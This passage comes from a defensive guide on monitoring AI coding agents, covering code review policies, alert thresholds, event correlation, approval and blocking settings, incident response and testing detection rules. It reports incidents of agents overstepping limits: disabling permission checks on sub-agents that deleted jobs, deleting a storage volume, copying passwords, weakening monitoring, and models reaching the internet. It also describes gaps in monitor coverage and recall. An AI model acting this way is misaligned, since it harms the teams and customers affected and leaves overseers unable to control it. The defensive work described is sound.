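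For the export preview, the company could start with a standing instructions file that requires every new route to name its permission. AWS also recommends a written specification of what must stay the same, which here could include the rule that only administrators may see customer data. The instructions make a secure result more likely but don't guarantee it, so the structural rule and the route comparison run after the agent finishes. A reviewing model then compares the change with the specification, and a person approves the merge.

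AWS advises companies not to let the agent that wrote the code review it. A new session helps, but two sessions of one model can miss the same flaws, so a different model is better where practical. Self-review still has some value. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a formal proof had shown to be vulnerable, and recognised the problem in 70. Every sample was vulnerable, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would flag safe code.

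A different model isn't a fully independent reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, based mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the eight models together missed 23 of the 265 flaws, far more than expected if their errors were independent.

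Like Anthropic's automated check, the reviewing model should see the developer's request and the code but not the agent's description of the change. Yang and colleagues cite research in which the framing of a pull request biased models' security reviews.

A sensible policy is to let a model raise an alert but never close one. If the rules find nothing and a different model finds nothing, a low-risk change such as a new label on the export button may not need a security reviewer. A person should approve any change that does one of the following:

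- removes or weakens a permission check;
- adds a route with no recorded permission, or makes one public;
- edits login, session, token, password-reset or cryptographic code;
- changes a test that expects a refusal;
- edits the permissions list or the path rule.

Defra's *Security*, guidance from the UK's environment department, requires a second reviewer for security-critical code. AWS recommends one for sensitive changes but warns against sending everything for human review.

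People also need help seeing the problem. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Only two participants found security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that a profile page took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other found problems by asking the assistant whether there were any. The participants were developers writing code, not security reviewers, but a busy colleague who approves a pull request may be no more alert.

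The alert should show the reviewer what the change allows as well as which lines it alters. For example, an alert that reads "Permission check removed in `export.py`" should add "A logged-out visitor can now download all customer records." The reviewer then doesn't have to work out the effect, and the developer who asked for a preview can confirm at once that nobody wanted that.

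## Setting thresholds, sorting alerts and stopping the agent

An agent's actions are so rarely harmful that even an accurate rule will raise mostly false alerts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) calculates how severe this problem is for systems that detect network break-ins. The same arithmetic applies to coding agents, and it is the main reason to alert on a few kinds of event instead of everything an agent does.

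### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 events a day, of which 2 are harmful. A rule tests every event. It has 90% recall, so on average it catches 90% of the harmful events, and it also flags 1% of the harmless ones. With these invented figures, an average day looks like this:

```
real alerts      2 × 90%          = 1.8
false alerts     99,998 × 1%      = about 1,000
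precision        1.8 ÷ 1,001.8    = 0.18%
```

Analysts would close about 550 false alerts for every real one. Better recall would hardly help, since a rule that caught every harmful event would still have a precision of 0.2%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for half the alerts to be real, the rule would have to flag no more than about one in 55,000 harmless events.

Axelsson's example was a small office network that recorded a million log entries a day and suffered two attempted intrusions, each of which left about ten entries. That makes 2 harmful entries in every 100,000, the same share as above. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a system that detected every intrusion could flag only 1 in every 100,000 harmless entries. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected, without measuring it, that nobody would bother to respond.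 Axelsson also had to assume the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to find.

A company can also improve precision by testing fewer events. Suppose 400 of the 100,000 events are infrastructure changes, new connections, added dependencies or access-control changes, and the rule tests only those:

| Events tested | Harmful events among them | Alerts a day | Precision | Share of all harmful events caught |
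|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 2 | About 1,000 | 0.18% | 90% |
| 400 in the four kinds | 2 | About 6 | 31% | 90% |
| 400 in the four kinds | 1 | About 5 | 18% | 45% |

In the last row, one harmful event falls outside the four kinds, perhaps because the agent read a file of passwords. The SOC would see a manageable queue in which nearly one alert in five was real, but it couldn't tell from the queue that the rule was missing more than half of the harm.

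The 1% false-alarm rate is probably too optimistic for the 400 events, because a harmless change to a cloud role looks much like a harmful one. At 10%, the rule would raise about 42 alerts a day with a precision of 4%, which is still far better than 1,000 alerts.

Real rates of harm depend on what counts as harmful. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts, some from a public collection and some from the researchers' own agents. In 1.9% of the public sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. If every session had 200 events and each affected session had one such lapse, the rate would be about 1 event in 10,500, nearly five times the rate in the example. But many of these lapses may have caused no damage.

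### How many alerts companies and laboratories see

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on AI-related alerts in companies. Fishbein works for Intezer, which sells automated alert triage and so benefits if customers think they have too many alerts to handle by hand. Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers' security teams and classed about 73,000 (0.43%) as AI-related. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. The article also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months and doesn't reconcile the two figures.

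Intezer classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% as real attacks. The real attacks, roughly 15 alerts, were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. None was a break-in caused by a company's own agent. "AI-related" therefore covers much more than coding agents, although Fishbein reports that developers' agents dominate the data.

Most of the noise came from rules that predate agents. At one customer, a single rule produced 55% of the alerts that Intezer's system rated critical. The rule treated the use of a standard Windows program as a sign of an intruder moving between machines, but a coding agent was using the program to set up a shell. A company can fix a fault like this by changing one rule.

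Exempting coding agents altogether would be a mistake. The real risks include an agent that copied every password in a Mac's keychain into a temporary file because it needed a single token, and another program that opened a tunnel from a developer's machine to the public internet. An exception should name the program, what started it and what it was doing, and should expire so that somebody has to reconsider it.

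Intezer's system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically, and only 5.4% reached a human analyst. This saves a great deal of work, but the customer may never see an important alert if the system misclassifies it. Analysts should therefore regularly check a random sample of the closed alerts.

Security teams had more alerts than they could handle even before agents became common. SecurityInfoWatch's *Prophet Security Report Highlights Urgent Need for AI in SOCs* reports that 40% of alerts went uninvestigated, based on a 2025 survey of nearly 300 security leaders. Prophet Security's *AI SOC Statistics* gives an average of 960 alerts a day. The figures are the leaders' own estimates, and Prophet Security sells automated triage. If they are roughly right, the rule that tests all 100,000 events would double an average team's load.

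AI laboratories have published less about alerts from their own coding agents. After a second filter removes false alarms, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use sends about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers for manual review, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. One of the monitors checks only 25% of the most consequential tool calls by common coding agents. A monitor that checks a quarter of calls and detects 90% of the harmful ones it checks can catch at most 23% of all harmful calls.

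Anthropic also missed an incident completely because nothing was monitoring the agents involved. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

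Google DeepMind has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks with a prototype monitor. Shah and Flynn (2026) don't give the number of alerts in *Securing the future of AI agents*, but they report that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, not hostile intent. They measure coverage (the share of activity the monitor sees) separately from recall, and doing so would expose a gap like the one at Anthropic.

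The worst incidents can be very rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search for models that had reached the open internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. If each of the four models accounts for one transcript, only one in every 2.3 million flagged transcripts was a real case. Anthropic used its own models to sort through the flagged transcripts, which few companies could afford to do on that scale.

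### From an event to an action

A company should set its thresholds according to how many alerts its analysts can investigate properly. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 alerts would take 250 hours a day, while six would take an hour and a half. To get from thousands of events to a handful of alerts, the company can process each event in five steps:

1. Add context: the task the developer gave the agent, the environment it is working in, and the identity of the agent and its owner.
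2. Score the event by how much harm it could do, how unusual it is, and how easily someone could reverse it.
3. Combine it with other events from the same session.
4. Route the result to somebody who can judge it.
5. Respond by recording the event, sending an alert, asking for approval or blocking the action.

An action's score can depend on the task and the account. Creating a private storage bucket in a test account is unremarkable if the task is a CSV export that needs somewhere to store large files. The same call deserves a higher score if the developer asked the agent to correct a spelling mistake, or if the bucket is in the production account.

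Scoring can use a quick test first and a more careful one afterwards. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code starts with a fast model that answers only yes or no. On 10,000 real tool calls, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A second pass, in which the model reasons about each flagged action, cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of real overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

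For the company with 100,000 events a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean 400 false alerts a day. That rate is acceptable in Claude Code because the check returns a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a mistake leads to one retry, whereas an analyst spends 15 minutes on each alert. The same check can therefore be accurate enough to block actions but raise too many false alarms to send every blocked action to a SOC. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a blocked action.

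The developer can usually say most quickly whether a task needed a new library or a test server. But a developer in a hurry may approve anything, and an intruder who controls the laptop could answer in the developer's place. Alerts about stolen credentials, outgoing data or production infrastructure should go straight to the SOC, and those about production infrastructure should also go to the team that runs it.

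Some alerts can wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, and ignoring the signals makes detection useless. With coding agents, waiting suits events that do no harm by themselves, such as a first visit to a documentation site, but not a database deletion, where there may be no second event to wait for.

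### Three events in one session

Suppose an agent installs a new package, reads a credential and contacts a new server, all in one session. Each happens often in ordinary work. Together they match the pattern of a malicious package that steals keys. The table shows how much difference the combination makes, using invented figures and assuming that 1 session in 10,000 is harmful:

| Event | Share of harmless sessions | Share of harmful sessions | Chance that a session with it is harmful |
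|---|---|---|---|
| New package | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| New destination | 5% | 80% | 0.16% |
| Credential read | 4% | 80% | 0.20% |
| All three | 0.1% | 32% | 3.1% |

A session with all three events is at least 15 times as likely to be harmful as a session flagged for any one of them. In a company with 1,000 sessions a day, replacing three separate rules with one that requires all three events would also cut alerts from about 190 a day to about one.

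The company has to count how often the combination occurs in harmless sessions. If it multiplied 10%, 5% and 4% instead, it would get 0.02% rather than 0.1%, and put the chance of harm at 14%. That estimate is too high because some harmless tasks produce all three events. Connecting an application to a new payment service, for example, requires the service's library, its key and a connection to its server.

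The order of events helps to separate such tasks from theft. So does knowing which program was responsible. In this invented alert, a package's install script read the key and a connection followed three seconds later:

```
URGENT    three linked events
session   4417 (coding agent), owner t.hall, development
task      "add CSV export to the admin page"

11:02:14  example-quote 1.4.2 installed; install script is new
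11:02:16  .aws/credentials read by node, started by that script
11:02:19  first contact with file-sync.example, 4 KB sent by node

action    session paused and network closed at 11:02:21
```

The line about the credentials needs an extra source of data, because ordinary process records show which programs started but not which files they opened. The company could log access to a short list of files that hold keys. It could also leave a realistic decoy key on each laptop. The decoy gives access to nothing and no task requires it, so any attempt to use it should trigger an urgent alert.

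Judging events together also catches plans that an agent carries out in small steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it.

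Harmful sequences can also span several sessions. An agent could write a key into a file on Monday, and another agent could find and use it on Wednesday. rud.is reports that Anthropic caught several attacks by compromised customer accounts only because it looked across many requests over time. A company could group events by session for urgent alerts and run a daily check that groups them by owner and repository.

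### Choosing between a record, an alert, an approval and a block

The right action depends on how bad the harm could be and whether anybody could reverse it in time. Shah and Flynn recommend delayed review for low-risk actions that are easy to undo, and blocking in real time for the most dangerous ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the four kinds of event, a company could start with these settings:

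| Kind of event | In development | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure change | Record new private resources. Alert on open ports and wider roles. Block changes to logging. | Require approval of the saved plan for deletions, public access and wider roles. Block direct changes from an agent's session. |
| New network connection | Alert on first contact. Block known bad destinations. | Block everything that isn't on the allowlist, and alert on each attempt. |
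| New or changed dependency | Record familiar packages. Require approval for packages with two or more signs of malice. Block known malicious packages. | Block releases that contain a malicious package or an exploited flaw the program can reach. Alert if a new advisory affects software already in service. |
| Authentication or access-control change | Alert when an agent removes a check or edits a test that expects a refusal. | Require a security reviewer's approval before the merge. Block the release if a visitor without permission gets in. |

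Development settings are looser because mistakes there usually affect only test data. But many laptops hold production keys, so a mistake on one of them could affect production. Until the company removes those keys, it should apply the production rules for new connections and dependencies to those laptops.

Approvals are the hardest of the four actions to use well. People tend to stop reading the requests, as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed, but they pay more attention to some than to others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of requests to run a single command. Many of those rejections are probably about the code's design rather than its safety, but people still seem more willing to disagree with a whole plan than with another command in a long series.

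Asking for approval less often also reduces delay. If an agent needs ten approvals a day and each takes 20 minutes to arrive, it spends more than three hours waiting, and its developer has a strong reason to switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A company that limited approvals to the cases in the table might need only a few each day. If nobody is available, such as overnight, a request should time out and count as a refusal, and the agent can continue with other parts of the task.

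Automated checks can replace many of the remaining prompts. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

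An outside test was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the check missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 operations scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had permitted, which is where Anthropic says its check is weakest, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. The result still supports keeping a person in charge of production changes, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes infrastructure changes.

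Blocks need some human attention too. A single block may be a false alarm, but an agent that is blocked five times in ten minutes is either stuck or looking for a way around the restriction. The company can hold back alerts for the first few blocks and then send one that lists them all. When Claude Code reaches a similar limit and no user is present to take over, it ends the session.

### Stopping the agent

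Halting an agent at once, as the NCSC advises, takes more than stopping the program, because its credentials, its background jobs and its changes all remain. A full response has six steps:

1. Pause the agent, along with any sub-agents and programs it has started. Pausing is safer than killing the process, which can lose events that the agent's software hasn't yet exported. Jobs that the agent started on a build server need stopping separately.
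2. Revoke the agent's credentials and any others it has read. On AWS, temporary credentials keep working until they expire unless an administrator adds a rule that refuses them.
3. Cut the machine's network access, but keep open the route that carries logs to the SIEM.
4. Preserve the logs. Copy the session transcript, the proxy and cloud logs, and the disk of the laptop or container before anyone starts cleaning up.
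5. Inform affected third parties, such as customers whose data has leaked or the owner of a server that the agent attacked.
6. Undo the changes, starting from a copy of the code and infrastructure that predates the session.

The team should undo the agent's changes last, because repairs can destroy evidence and an agent that still has its credentials could make the same change again. However, someone should close an open database port at once, after noting its settings, because data may be leaking through it. The team should also start restoring a deleted database early if it may soon become unrecoverable.

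Software can carry out the first three steps within seconds, and for the most urgent alerts it should do so without waiting for an analyst. OpenAI's monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A mistaken pause does little harm, so the company can accept many more false alarms than it could if each one interrupted an analyst. Revoking credentials needs stronger evidence, particularly when the agent shares them with its developer.

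Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, describes an even firmer response that Anthropic added to its test environments after its models had attacked real systems. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That makes sense for a security test, where ending a run does little harm, but a pause is usually enough for a developer's agent halfway through a day's work.

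Companies may find informing third parties the least familiar step. The AI Security Institute contained its own agents within an hour of the alert, but needed GitHub's help to deal with what they had left behind. Lowenstein Sandler reports that GitHub suspended the account an agent had created, worked with the institute to remove the agent's material, and notified affected users. A company should decide in advance who would contact third parties and what evidence they could share.

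Sometimes the third party finds out first. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected and disclosed an intrusion into its production systems. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. An outsider who reports an agent will probably have only a time and an IP address, so the SOC needs to be able to use those to find the agent's session.

If the leak includes customers' personal data, the company may also have a legal deadline for reporting it. UK data protection law generally requires companies to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A team that hasn't kept the logs will struggle to describe the breach in its report.

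### Testing the rules with planted events

A company can't measure recall by waiting for real incidents. Reviewing random events hardly helps either. If 2 events in 100,000 are harmful, a review of 1,000 random events would find one about once in 50 attempts. Planting harmless events that should trigger each alert is much more efficient:

| Kind of event | Harmless planted event | When the real event would do harm |
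|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure change | Delete an empty database in a test account that the rules treat as production | At once |
| New network connection | Send random text to a new web domain that the company owns | As soon as the data leaves |
| New dependency | Install a new package from the private registry, with an install script that only writes a line to a log | Within seconds of installation |
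| Access-control change | Remove the permission check from a dummy page on a branch that nobody will merge | When the code goes into service |

A planted package must never go on a public registry, where strangers could install it. The test should run under an agent's identity and send its events through the usual logs, because a missing log is as likely to cause a failure as a faulty rule. The head of the SOC should know about the test, but the analyst on duty should not, so that the test measures how people respond to an alert they don't expect. The company should also stage a whole sequence of events, such as a new package that reads a decoy key and contacts a new server.

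Twenty planted events can reveal a broken rule, but they are too few to prove that a rule works well. Even if all 20 raise an alert, the rule's true recall could be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The tests also don't measure precision. To estimate it, the company has to record how analysts close ordinary alerts and recheck a sample of them.

People who write a rule tend to test it by planting events it already catches. Axelsson objected similarly to an early comparison of intrusion detectors, because the detectors' developers had practised on data very like the test data. One remedy is to let somebody else write the tests and keep some of them secret. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved its automated check, Apollo tried a set of attacks that Anthropic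 had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the old version would have missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old version would have caught. A company should therefore rerun all its old tests whenever it changes a rule.

Past incidents also make good tests, because nobody designed them to suit the rule. OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be low in severity. A company without its own incidents could recreate published ones. For example, it could imitate the PocketOS incident, in which an agent deleted a real storage volume, by using a test token to delete an empty one.

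Each test should record five timestamps: when the event happened, when the log arrived, when the alert fired, when a person opened it and when the agent stopped. The longest gap is often the wait for a person, which averaged 56 minutes in Prophet Security's survey. CloudTrail takes about five minutes to deliver an entry, so if the alert depends on it, about an hour passes before anybody looks. Prophet Security also cites CrowdStrike, a security company, which found that criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they enter, and that the fastest took 27 seconds.

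The company can then compare the time it takes to stop the agent with the last column of the table. An hour may be soon enough for a removed permission check if the code won't go into service until the next day, but it is too slow for an install script that sends a key away within seconds. Analysts can't respond that quickly, so the company has to hold the package before installation or let software pause the session.
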